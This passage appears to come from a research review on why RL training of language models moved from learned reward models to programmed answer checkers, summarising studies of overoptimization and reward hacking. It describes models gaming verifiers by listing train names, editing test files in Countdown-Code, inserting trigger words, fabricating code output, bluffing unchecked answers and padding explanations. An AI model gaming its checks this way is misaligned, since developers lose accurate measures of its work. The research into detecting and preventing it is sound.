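The two explanations therefore overlap, but some evidence can still distinguish them. The reward rose steadily while accuracy fell for both Huang and colleagues' policy and Choudhury's, which fixed noise can't cause. Larger batches are another test, since they should help if the errors are noise but do little or make things worse if the policy is exploiting them.

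Whether a program gives the cleaner signal depends on the problems. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compares policies trained with a rule-based verifier and with a strong model-based one. The choice made little difference on DeepScaleR, a dataset in which many of the answers are numbers from competitions, but the model-based verifier made a large difference on problems whose answers were more complex mathematical objects. The clean signal of 2025 therefore came partly from choosing problems with short, standard answers. That supports the cost explanation, since developers went first to the tasks on which a simple script was good enough.

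### Preference training that stops paying off

A learned reward could also lose its value without being hacked. Hou and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, studied this just before the shift. They trained more than 20 models, with policies and reward models ranging from 9 billion to 200 billion parameters. Each reward model learned from preferences on chat and from right-or-wrong labels on mathematics and code. They then trained policies on the reward models' scores, mostly with PPO, and tested them on separate benchmarks.

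With more than 200,000 training prompts, the reward rose steadily. Scores on mathematics and coding benchmarks rose quickly at first but improved only marginally later in the run. The researchers concluded that RLHF does not scale as well as pretraining, and suggested that inaccurate rewards might be the reason.

Sampling more responses per prompt helped only a little. The starting 9-billion-parameter model averaged 50.7% on five benchmarks. Training with a reward model of the same size raised this to 52.3% with four responses per prompt and 53.0% with 16. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, four responses gave 53.5% and 16 gave 53.6%. Using the larger reward model therefore helped more than quadrupling the number of samples, which suggests that random noise in the scores was not the main limit.

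Larger policies also gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4% for the 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for the 200-billion-parameter one. A stronger policy may learn less from a fixed reward model, but it also starts closer to the benchmark's maximum score. Gao and colleagues had seen a larger policy gain less for that second reason.

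A plateau might look like evidence against overoptimization, since the true quality didn't fall. Gao and colleagues' formula shows why it isn't. If $u$ is the distance the policy has moved, as a fraction of the distance at which quality peaks, the share of the maximum gain that the policy has at that point is

$$u(1 - \log u)$$

This equals 0.85 at half the peak distance and again at 1.6 times it. The KL divergence grows about tenfold between those two points, while the gain stays within 15% of its peak. The top of such a curve would look flat when measured on a few noisy benchmarks. Hou and colleagues may have stopped before the decline, or there may have been no decline. They also didn't train a policy on the same prompts with an answer check, so some of the plateau could be due to the prompts or the policy rather than the reward.

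Another of their results suggests the reward model still contained useful information. Using it to pick the best of several responses improved reasoning scores considerably more than training with the same number of responses per prompt did. They took this as a sign that policy training could be improved.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied how quickly a policy can learn from a reward. They focused on reward variance, which measures how much the scores differ among responses that the policy is likely to give. For two responses $y$ and $y'$ drawn independently from the policy, it is

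$$\text{reward variance} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{average of}\,\bigl(r(y) - r(y')\bigr)^2$$

If a reward model gives nearly the same score to every likely response, the policy has almost nothing to learn from, even if the model ranks the responses correctly. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance of these scores to the power of −1/3. When the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer.

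The researchers tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with a strong reward model standing in for the true reward. One reward ranked every pair of responses correctly, but the researchers had compressed the gaps between its scores. It trained the policy much more slowly than less accurate rewards with higher variance. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. For the first couple of passes, training on an inaccurate reward model with high variance worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, the true reward leveled off sooner under the inaccurate models, and in some cases began to fall.

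A learned reward can therefore do better in a short run even if its flaws would show in a long one. This may be why DeepSeek's reward model for code outperformed raw test results in 2024, though DeepSeek didn't measure reward variance. This pattern fits the overoptimization explanation better than the cost explanation, because the advantage of a more accurate reward appears only as training continues.

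An answer check also lets developers choose problems with high reward variance. If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$, a reward of 0 or 1 has variance $p(1-p)$, which is highest, at 0.25, when the policy solves the problem half the time, and at least 0.16 when the pass rate is between 20% and 80%. Developers can therefore keep the variance high by filtering problems by pass rate, and can repeat this as the policy improves. It is harder to find prompts on which a general reward model separates good responses from bad ones, because nobody knows the right scores.

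Low variance doesn't explain Hou and colleagues' plateau, however. The reward in their runs kept rising, so the policy could still learn from the scores, but the connection between higher scores and better answers had weakened.

### Would almost any reward have worked?

Better base models, which have finished pretraining but not post-training, may also explain some of the shift. Lambert says several sources suggest that this kind of reinforcement learning became viable only with models from about 2024 onwards. If those models could already reason and needed only a little training to use that ability, the quality of the reward might hardly matter.

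In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with GRPO for 300 steps and replaced the answer check with increasingly poor substitutes. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Which responses earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
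| Those matching the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Those matching a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A random half | 21.4 |
| Those with something in an answer box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct ones. The researchers traced much of this to the model's habit of writing Python code while working on a problem, although it couldn't run the code. It did this in 65% of its responses before training and in more than 90% afterwards, and it was much more accurate when it wrote code. Starting each response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points, but lowered the score of one of Meta's Llama models by almost 22.

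A random reward gives good and bad responses the same advantage on average, so it's still puzzling that it could strengthen a useful habit. The researchers proposed clipping as the explanation. Clipping is a rule in GRPO that limits how much more likely a token can become within a round of updates. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, while one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. This favors whatever the model already tends to do. Without clipping, random rewards no longer produced a dependable improvement over 650 steps.

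Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They derived limits on the effect of clipping and concluded that it provides no meaningful learning signal. In their account, clipping makes the policy's output less varied, which doesn't by itself improve accuracy. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another model from Alibaba. But they cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes made performance worse.

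When Shao and colleagues tested Llama and the Allen Institute's OLMo models instead of Qwen, the spurious rewards usually produced no gain and sometimes a loss, while rewarding correct answers still clearly improved OLMo. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B benefited less on the 2025 AIME competition, whose problems are newer than its training data. The substitute rewards changed its score there by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage.

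Wu and colleagues think the older problems were in the model's training data. When they gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems. On a newer set, it never reproduced the rest exactly. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this account with an analysis of the model's layers, some of which appear to switch it from reasoning to recalling memorized answers.

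Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems, so that memory could not influence the results, and trained the same Qwen model on them. Correct rewards steadily improved the model. Random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve it, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged its mathematical ability. The quality of the reward therefore matters a great deal when the model has to learn something new.

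These results weaken some of the evidence in favor of learned rewards. If a Qwen2.5 model can improve for 300 steps on random scores, it may also improve for that long on a learned reward that contains little information. A successful short run on one of these models, tested on older problems, is therefore weak evidence that the reward is robust. The collapses are harder to dismiss because they happened despite any such help from the base model.

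### How good does a base model have to be?

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested how early reinforcement learning can begin. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, many of them from mathematical texts, and used GRPO with an answer check to train copies saved along the way. This raised the score of a copy that had seen only 4 billion tokens from about 2% to about 18% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Some runs on early copies failed, depending on the random seed, but by 10 billion tokens reinforcement learning alone did as well as fine-tuning on worked solutions followed by reinforcement learning.

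A small model of this kind is far weaker than those of 2024, so the minimum ability is lower than Lambert's account might suggest, at least for easy problems. That minimum also depends on the subject. On harder competition problems, training the early copies directly was less effective. Enlarging the model to 4 billion parameters raised its scores but not the improvement from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the small model's pretraining increased that improvement substantially.

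The base model's success rate matters more for answer checks than for reward models. With an answer check, GRPO needs a group of responses that includes both passes and failures. With 16 responses per problem, a policy that solves a problem 0.1% of the time produces such a group in fewer than 2% of attempts. At a success rate of 2%, the figure is 28%, and at 18% it is 96%. A reward model can give different scores to 16 wrong answers, so it may provide some guidance when a check provides none. As base models improved, developers lost this reason to use a reward model.

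Better base models therefore help to explain why answer checks became good enough only around 2024, and so why developers didn't shift to them earlier. They don't explain why anyone would stop using a learned reward, since a better base model should also learn more easily from a reward model. They may partly explain why developers chose mathematics and code. Programs could check answers in both subjects, but models also knew them well already, because the web contains a great deal of both.

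### How much of the measured gain is real?

If training on verifiable rewards improved models less than developers reported, there is less for cost, clean answers and better base models to explain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*. In most of them, the starting model's reported score was well below the score in its official release or in standardized tests. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model does when tested properly. Much of the apparent progress could have come from learning to put the answer in the expected format, which better prompts can achieve without training.

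Later work by Shao and colleagues supports this criticism. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post, reports that an irrelevant prompt alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4%. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen models can occur without real improvement in ability.

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) retested several published models under the same conditions, averaging over 32 attempts per problem. Some small models scored much lower on the 2024 AIME problems than originally reported. Open-RS3 fell from 46.7% to 30.9%, and STILL-3 from 39.3% to 31.5%. The scores of the best-known larger models barely changed. The DAPO model rose from 50.0% to 51.6%, and a 14-billion-parameter NVIDIA model lost 1.3 points.

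Tu and colleagues also found that training can raise a score by making a model more willing to guess. On a set of factual questions, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 unanswered, while R1 left 81. R1 was also more accurate on the questions that both models attempted (34.6% compared with 27.5%), so guessing accounts for only part of the difference in score. They still consider verifiable rewards effective, but object to treating every higher score as better reasoning.

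A deeper criticism is that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already find. To test this, researchers compare pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, before and after training. If a model improves on a single attempt but not on 32, training has probably made it more consistent without extending what it can solve. Several studies have found this pattern.

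Bansal and colleagues found this pattern only when reinforcement learning followed fine-tuning on worked solutions. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, it did better with both one attempt and 32. On Wu and colleagues' newly generated arithmetic, training with correct rewards also took the model beyond its previous limit. Tu and colleagues cite ProRL, a project that trained for much longer and reported solutions that repeated sampling from the base model did not produce. Its largest gains were on problems where the base model had struggled.

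So at least some of the improvement is real, and on new problems it depends on correct rewards. But Wu and colleagues compared correct answers with random and wrong ones, and Bansal and colleagues used only an answer check. Neither team trained a policy on a good reward model, which might also have taught the policy something new.

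## Do programmed checkers fail under the same pressure?

If optimization pressure breaks rewards, it should break a flawed program too. A program that compares final answers in mathematics has few flaws to exploit, so researchers have studied checkers with a known weakness. In most of these experiments, they could also compute the true reward and so see exactly when the policy stopped doing the task.

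### Rules that only list the examples

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle lists the cars of several trains and which trains go east. The model has to write a rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The checker applies the rule to the same trains and accepts it if it gets every direction right. A model can therefore pass without finding a rule, by writing that train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east, and so on.

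To catch this, the researchers renamed the trains and checked the model's answer again. A rule about red cars still works with the new names, but a list of the old names fails. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the original check but failed after the renaming.

Out of 1,000 puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano took a shortcut on 368 and the larger GPT-5 on 4. GPT-5 mini took none at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Almost all the shortcuts were on the harder half of the puzzles. Older OpenAI models such as GPT-4o took none, and neither did three small models from the French company Mistral. Helff and colleagues attribute the difference to verifiable rewards, but they had to guess how OpenAI trained its models. The Allen Institute's open models allow a better comparison. OLMo 3 32B took no shortcuts, while OLMo 3.1 32B, which had the same training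 plus more reinforcement learning, took 13.

The researchers then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with the original checker as its reward and one with the renaming check. With the original checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The original score then kept climbing while the renamed score leveled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero.

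So an ordinary program failed about as early as the learned rewards in Huang et al. and Choudhury, which broke down after 200 to 450 steps. Its failure was milder, because the true score stopped rising but didn't fall.

### A loophole that most models ignored

A loophole doesn't always lead to hacking. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which a model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The problem and the test are in separate files, and the model can earn the reward by altering either one. A calculation hidden from the model checks whether the expression solves the original problem.

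The researchers used reinforcement learning to train eight open models on this task. Two learned to hack it, while the other six got better at the arithmetic even though the loophole was open throughout.

The results changed when the researchers first fine-tuned the models on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, which is standard practice, but o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. About 1.2% of the solutions, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. After this fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B still had a hacking rate near zero when reinforcement learning began, but by the end they hacked more than 96% of the time. Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero.

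The checker was equally flawed in both experiments, so its flaw alone can't explain the difference. Lyu and colleagues' exposure formula can explain at least part of it, because the fine-tuning examples made the policy more likely to cheat from the start. In another test with 2,000 examples, raising the share of cheating solutions from 5% to 10% or 20% made hacking start earlier.

Researchers have also documented reward hacking in laboratories' production coding environments, as Khalifa and colleagues note.

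### Random errors mostly slow training down

Other experiments seem to show that verifiable rewards can tolerate a lot of error. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped 40% of the rewards for mathematics problems, so many correct answers earned nothing and many wrong ones earned full reward. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% with no rewards flipped.

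This is possible because the average reward rises with accuracy at a rate of $1 - m - f$, where $m$ is the verifier's false negative rate and $f$ its false positive rate. With 40% of rewards flipped, that rate is still 0.2. *Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, analyzes this quantity, which is known as Youden's index. Verifier errors slow learning but don't change its end result as long as the index is positive. If it is negative, training makes the model less accurate.

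Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found similar tolerance in programming. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of responses. With 20% of groups reversed, the average score was within 1 point of the 89.0% that clean rewards produced, and with 30% it was about 2 points lower. At 40%, the score dropped substantially. Results varied enough between runs that the true loss at 20% could be nearly 3 points.

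Reversing a group changes the sign of every advantage in it. If that happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $1 - 2p$ times the correct one. At 20%, that factor is 0.6, so training still moves in the right direction. Reversing individual responses did more harm than reversing whole groups at the same rate.

In both studies, the errors in the rewards were random, so the policy had no consistent mistake to learn. Plesner and colleagues redrew the errors each time a problem came up, and they say their controlled experiments don't cover a verifier with persistent blind spots. Real checkers do have such blind spots, because a test suite that misses a bug once will keep missing it.

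Tolerance for reward errors also depends on the model. *Spurious Rewards* showed that Qwen models can improve in mathematics on rewards that contain no information, and *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that noisy rewards work better when the model already suits the task. So Lv and colleagues' result with a Qwen model probably overstates how much reward error models can usually tolerate in training.

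### Wrong answer keys

An error in an answer key persists, because the program rewards the same wrong answer every time. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues found that rewarding wrong answers produced most of the gain from rewarding correct ones. Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked those wrong answers in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and found that at least 16% were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had treated two equal expressions as different.

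With those removed, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on wrong answers scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct ones. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting something in an answer box. Using random numbers as the answer key left the model worse than before training.

Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human mistakes. They checked 600 entries in a dataset for turning questions into database queries and found errors in 372. Models trained on the original entries were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

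A wrong answer key does the most harm when the policy already tends to give that wrong answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) calls these wrong labels active. If the key lists 41 and the policy never answers 41, the label is inactive and the problem is merely wasted. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested the harmful kind by replacing correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer. With up to 30% replaced, most results stayed close to those from clean labels. Qwen models tolerated as much as 70% on mathematics and science, but they got worse at 50% on graph problems, as Llama did.

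### False positives can change what a policy learns

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic errors on the same task. The researchers trained two small models to add and subtract decimals. With a perfect checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90% within 500 steps. The researchers then added one type of error at a time.

Random errors and systematic false negatives only delayed learning. In the most extreme case, the checker rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo instead learned to insert repeated English words, which made the language detector misidentify the language.

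Systematic false positives were more harmful. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to start with that word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. Accuracy rose but leveled off too low, since nearly every response earned the reward, leaving little to learn from. When the word was "python", the model began writing code it couldn't run and making up the output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

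These phrases had different effects because they came with different behavior. The researchers compared the true reward of responses containing each phrase with the average for all responses. Rewarding a common phrase led to a plateau if the phrase usually accompanied good work, and to collapse if it usually accompanied bad work. Rare phrases that accompanied bad work had little effect because training seldom reinforced them.

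The checker's overall error rate didn't predict how much it harmed training. In one test, the checker accepted answers slightly too high or too low, and accuracy leveled off. When it accepted errors on only one side, it made strictly fewer mistakes, but training went worse, presumably because the policy learned to err in that direction.

Answer matching has worked so well in mathematics partly because its mistakes are mostly false negatives, which a policy can learn to avoid by writing its answers differently.

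### Tasks where a program can confirm only one answer

Some false positives come from the task itself. A test can prove that a function has a bug, but no finite set of tests can prove that it has none. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies models that have to say whether a function is correct. Answering "buggy" earns a reward $r$ if the model supplies an input on which the function fails. Answering "correct" always earns $b$, even when the function is buggy, because that answer isn't checked.

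If a share $p$ of the model's attempts to show a bug succeed, answering honestly earns $pr$ on average. It beats bluffing when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

One model started with a success rate of 73.5%, so if a bluff earns a reward of 1, a proven bug has to earn more than 1.36 to exceed the threshold. In experiments on code, logic problems and school mathematics, no run above the threshold ended with the model almost always bluffing. But when the reward for honesty was too high, with $pr/b$ at 3, two code models called about half of the correct functions buggy.

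The researchers also replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded the honest answer at random, at the model's initial success rate, so both rewards had the same average value at first. On a logic task just below the threshold, with $pr/b$ at 0.95, all four models trained with the checker began bluffing and then recovered, ending 68% to 85% honest. All four trained with the lottery kept bluffing. Getting better at proving answers raises the average reward from a real checker but not from a lottery. Random errors can therefore be more harmful than you would expect from their average size if they remove the benefit of improving.

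### When the share of accepted errors grows

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out mathematically when a flawed checker misdirects training. They assume that the checker accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. Every response is then correct, an accepted error, or rejected. Let $p$ be the share of responses that the checker accepts, and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are errors. The policy's accuracy is $p(1-q)$.

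Training raises $p$, because that is all the reward measures. It can raise or lower $q$. To find out which, the researchers consider the change in the model's weights that would make each group of responses more probable. Call these directions $s_G$ for correct responses, $s_H$ for accepted errors and $s_N$ for rejected responses. The share of errors grows whenever

$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

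The term with $q$ is never negative. It reflects how errors tend to reinforce themselves, since they contribute to the reward in proportion to how common they are. The other term, which the paper calls leakage, measures whether the change that favors correct responses over rejected ones also favors errors over correct responses. If leakage is negative enough, the share of errors shrinks.

Suppose the policy has only three possible responses, one of each kind, and a separate parameter for each. The leakage is then −1 and the other term is $2q$, so errors grow as a share of accepted responses only if they already make up more than half of them.

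In a real model, the responses share parameters, and a small fraction of errors can be enough. The three-input Fibonacci test from earlier checks a function on 0, 1 and 10. Functions with no special cases often fail on 0 or 1. Correct functions handle the first two numbers separately and calculate the rest. The incorrect functions that pass treat all three test inputs as special cases and calculate nothing. Suppose we rate these three kinds of function 0, 1 and 2 for how much they rely on special cases, and training can adjust only a single weight $w$. This weight multiplies the probability of each kind by $e^{w}$ for every point of its rating, and the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1.

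| $w$ | Correct | Accepted errors | Rejected | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 58% | 18% | 24% | 76% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% | 8% | 92% |
| 3 | 30% | 68% | 2% | 98% |

Acceptance and accuracy both rise at first, because using more special cases turns failing functions into correct ones. Then accuracy falls while acceptance keeps rising. Overoptimizing a reward model produces the same pattern, but here the checker is a script with three tests. Because the leakage is 1, the share of errors grows from the start, even while it is small.

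Accuracy begins to fall later, once the shift towards errors outweighs the gain from passing more often. With a dot for the rate of change, Moya and colleagues write this condition as

$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p}$$

At $w = 2$ in the example, the left side is 0.23 and the right side is 0.06, so accuracy is falling by about 0.17 per unit of $w$.

The researchers tested the theory on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. The model had to replace a sequence of digits according to rules, but the checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the correct last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the reward. After 20 rounds of training, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had made this failure likely by first fine-tuning the model on examples of which 30% were wrong answers that the checker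 would accept. The experiment shows that the mechanism works in a language model, but doesn't show how often it arises naturally.

### Why the training record isn't enough

Moya and colleagues proved that a developer can't detect this problem from the training logs alone. Suppose two tasks use the same checker, but everything it accepts is correct in one task and some of it is wrong in the other. The policy would receive the same rewards in both, so the two training runs would have the same responses, probabilities and gradients, and would look the same in every other respect. A monitor that relied on the logs would therefore raise the alarm equally often in both.

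For the same reason, no correction based only on these records can be guaranteed to reduce errors without also reducing correct responses. This limit also applies to a KL penalty, which depends only on the policy and its starting point.

The proof doesn't rule out that a person or another model could spot the errors by reading the responses. But doing so requires information about the task that the checker's rewards don't contain. Helff and colleagues' renaming test also adds such information.

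An audit directly determines whether an accepted response is correct. At each training step, the researchers calculated the change in weights that would make the audited errors less likely, removed the part that would slow the rise in acceptance, and added the rest to the ordinary update. In the digit task, accuracy reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter of them.

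A simpler method is to switch to a perfect checker from time to time. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using one every tenth step was mostly enough to prevent a plateau, but they needed one every second step to prevent a collapse.

Developers can also audit a checker before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing, a software-testing technique in which a program generates many unusual inputs to see which ones the checker wrongly accepts. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, cite an audit by Rajan in which the checkers for 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering problems, accepted an incorrect solution.

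### Errors that work on every problem

A developer can't tell from a list of accepted errors which ones training will reinforce. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied one property that affects this, the number of problems on which the checker accepts the same wrong answer.

In one experiment, a tiny transformer was trained on 64 single-digit multiplication problems. For each problem, the checker accepted the correct product and one wrong two-digit number. In some runs every problem had its own wrong number, and in others all 64 shared one. The checker's error rate was the same in both cases. Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of the responses that earned a reward. When every problem had its own wrong number, training reduced this share to 2.5%, and true accuracy was 97%. When all the problems shared one, the share ended at 16%, and true accuracy was 84%.

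The policy uses the same weights for every problem, so when the checker rejects a wrong number on one problem, training makes that number less likely there and, to some extent, on every other problem. A wrong number that is rewarded on one problem and rejected on 63 others therefore tends to disappear. If it is rewarded on all of them, training never makes it less likely in this way. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the model, so that learning on one couldn't affect another, the number of problems sharing an error no longer mattered.

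The 16% is an average over ten runs that ranged from 2% to 56%, so it doesn't clearly show that training made the shared error more common. The evidence was stronger at a higher learning rate and with GRPO, where the shared error became dominant in most runs. At very high learning rates, even errors confined to one problem became more common.

Two repairs can therefore look equally good but have very different effects. Li and colleagues started with a checker that accepted both shared and separate errors, then fixed either the shared error or an equal number of separate ones. Fixing the shared error led to accuracy 8 points higher than fixing the separate ones at the usual learning rate, and 38 points higher at a larger one.

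Earlier studies may disagree because some checker errors can be exploited on many tasks and others on only one. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared weak and strengthened test suites for code and reported that the wrong programs a trained model produced were ones its base model already produced. A gap in a test suite usually helps with only one task. The loophole in Countdown-Code works on every problem, and training there made hacking far more common. Nobody has yet measured how widely errors in real checkers are shared across tasks, so this explanation is still a hypothesis.

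### One exact reward, degraded seven ways

Most of these experiments test either a program or a network, but Arunkumar and colleagues compared both against the same ground truth. Their task uses sets of rules that decide whether an AI agent may take an action, based on ten features such as its role and the tool it would use. A 4-billion-parameter model has to explain each decision by citing the features responsible. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations of values, so a program can work out exactly which features mattered. The true score, from 0 to 1, is high if an explanation cites every feature in a set sufficient to determine the decision and few irrelevant ones.

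The researchers then degraded this reward in seven ways and trained the model for 150 steps on each version. The model scored 0.731 before training. Where the table shows two scores, they come from separate runs.

| Reward used in training | Final true score |
|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0.838, 0.905 |
| One rule missing from the checker | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | 0.865 |
| Similar features treated as the same | 0.844, 0.806 |
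| 5% of features misread at random | 0.821 |
| 15% of features misread at random | 0.678, 0.648 |
| 30% of features misread at random | 0.641 |
| Only the decision checked | 0.714 |
| No penalty for irrelevant features | 0.692 |
| Any set of features that guarantees the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |

Training with the judge produced about as good a policy as training with the exact reward, while several programs made the model worse than before training. Among the programs that read features correctly, the worst rewarded any set of features that guaranteed the decision. Citing almost every feature always passes that test, and the model learned to pad its explanations. In one run, the model scored 0.940 on new cases under the flawed reward, but its true score was 0.667.

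Checking only the decision failed for another reason. The model already got the decision right nearly every time, so every response in a group earned the same reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

The judge's task was easy, however. A Claude Haiku model listed the features an explanation cited, and a program calculated the score from that list. This is closer to comparing an answer with a key than to judging the quality of an essay. The researchers also did only one run, of 150 steps, which is too short to show whether a policy would eventually find the judge's weaknesses.

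The random errors did more harm here than in Plesner and colleagues' experiments. Misreading each of ten features 15% of the time causes at least one error in about 80% of responses, so a low error rate per feature can make the reward very noisy.

Before training, the researchers measured how often each flawed reward preferred the worse of two explanations, which they call its selection error. A reward can give inaccurate scores and still be useful if it ranks responses correctly, because GRPO compares responses within a group. The checker with a missing rule gave scores far below the true ones but trained a good policy. Selection error predicted the damage fairly well, but for the same selection error, rewards that were too generous did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that were too harsh.

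When the researchers repeated the experiment with different software and models, the padding came back in all ten runs, but it lowered the score by only 0.017 to 0.096 points, compared with 0.218 originally. They tested several explanations for the difference, and none accounted for it. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

### Is "learned or programmed" the right dividing line?

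Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey of the field, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that the underlying problem is the gap between a score and what it stands for, whatever produces the score. The experiments support this. A script that checks trains by name failed within a few hundred steps, and a language model with a narrow task did as well as the exact reward. The overoptimization explanation is right that heavy training finds the flaws in a reward, and this applies to programs too. The simplest version of the cost explanation, which treats a checker's mistakes as just noise, works for random errors and most false negatives but not for systematic false positives.

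The distinction is still somewhat useful in practice, because networks and programs tend to make different mistakes. An answer matcher's false positives usually come from a wrong key, which affects a single problem. If Li and colleagues' results apply to large models, training on thousands of other problems would tend to suppress those errors, except where the wrong key matches a mistake the model already makes. The judges that Zhao and colleagues fooled accepted the same near-empty responses on many problems, so a policy that found one could use it almost anywhere. This may be why answer matching could support a run as long as R1-Zero's when many learned rewards could not.

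Unit tests are less safe than answer matching. A missing test may affect only one task, but a weakness in the system that runs the tests can affect every task. Once someone finds the flaw, a program is easier to repair than a learned judge. Helff and colleagues closed their loophole by renaming the trains, whereas Zhao and colleagues had to retrain their judge.

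## How do later training pipelines combine learned and verifiable rewards?

DeepSeek used preference rewards only for the last 400 steps of R1's training. Pipelines published since combine learned and verifiable rewards in more elaborate ways. In each, the developers restrict, check or retrain the learned reward, and where they do so suggests where they had seen it break or expected it to.

### Sending each task to a different reward

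Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025), in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared how long different rewards stayed useful within one training system. In their system, programs score the tasks they can check, for example by running code in a sandbox. A generative reward model scores other tasks by comparing the policy's response with a reference. For reasoning problems, the reference is the known answer. Creative writing has no known answer, so the researchers sampled several responses from the model before reinforcement learning and used a Bradley-Terry reward model to pick the best one as the reference.

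They then followed the test scores for tasks under each reward.

| Reward | Test scores during training |
|---|---|
| Programs | Rose throughout |
| Generative reward model with a known answer | Rose until about step 2,800 |
| Generative reward model with a selected response, or Bradley-Terry model | Rose until about step 2,100, then fell |

The overoptimization explanation predicts this order, and the run was several times longer than most controlled experiments on learned rewards. The order also suggests that a learned reward stays useful for longer when the answer is known. But the tasks differed along with the rewards, so writing might have peaked earlier than mathematics under any reward. A single policy also learned all the tasks at once, so training on one could have lowered the scores on another. The paper is also inconsistent about mathematics, which it lists among the abilities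 that rose and then declined in the first run, while later saying that mathematics scores in the initial trial improved steadily.

In that first run, Shen and colleagues added 5 million new prompts to their original 1 million, but performance didn't improve. It peaked at around step 3,500 and then slowly declined. The generative reward model scored responses from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning as good as the reference, and responses to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5. This should have looked suspicious, since the references were correct answers or the best of several attempts. When the researchers read the high-scoring responses, they found that many were worse than the references and contained patterns that inflated the score. Reward hacking was more common and more severe at higher scores.

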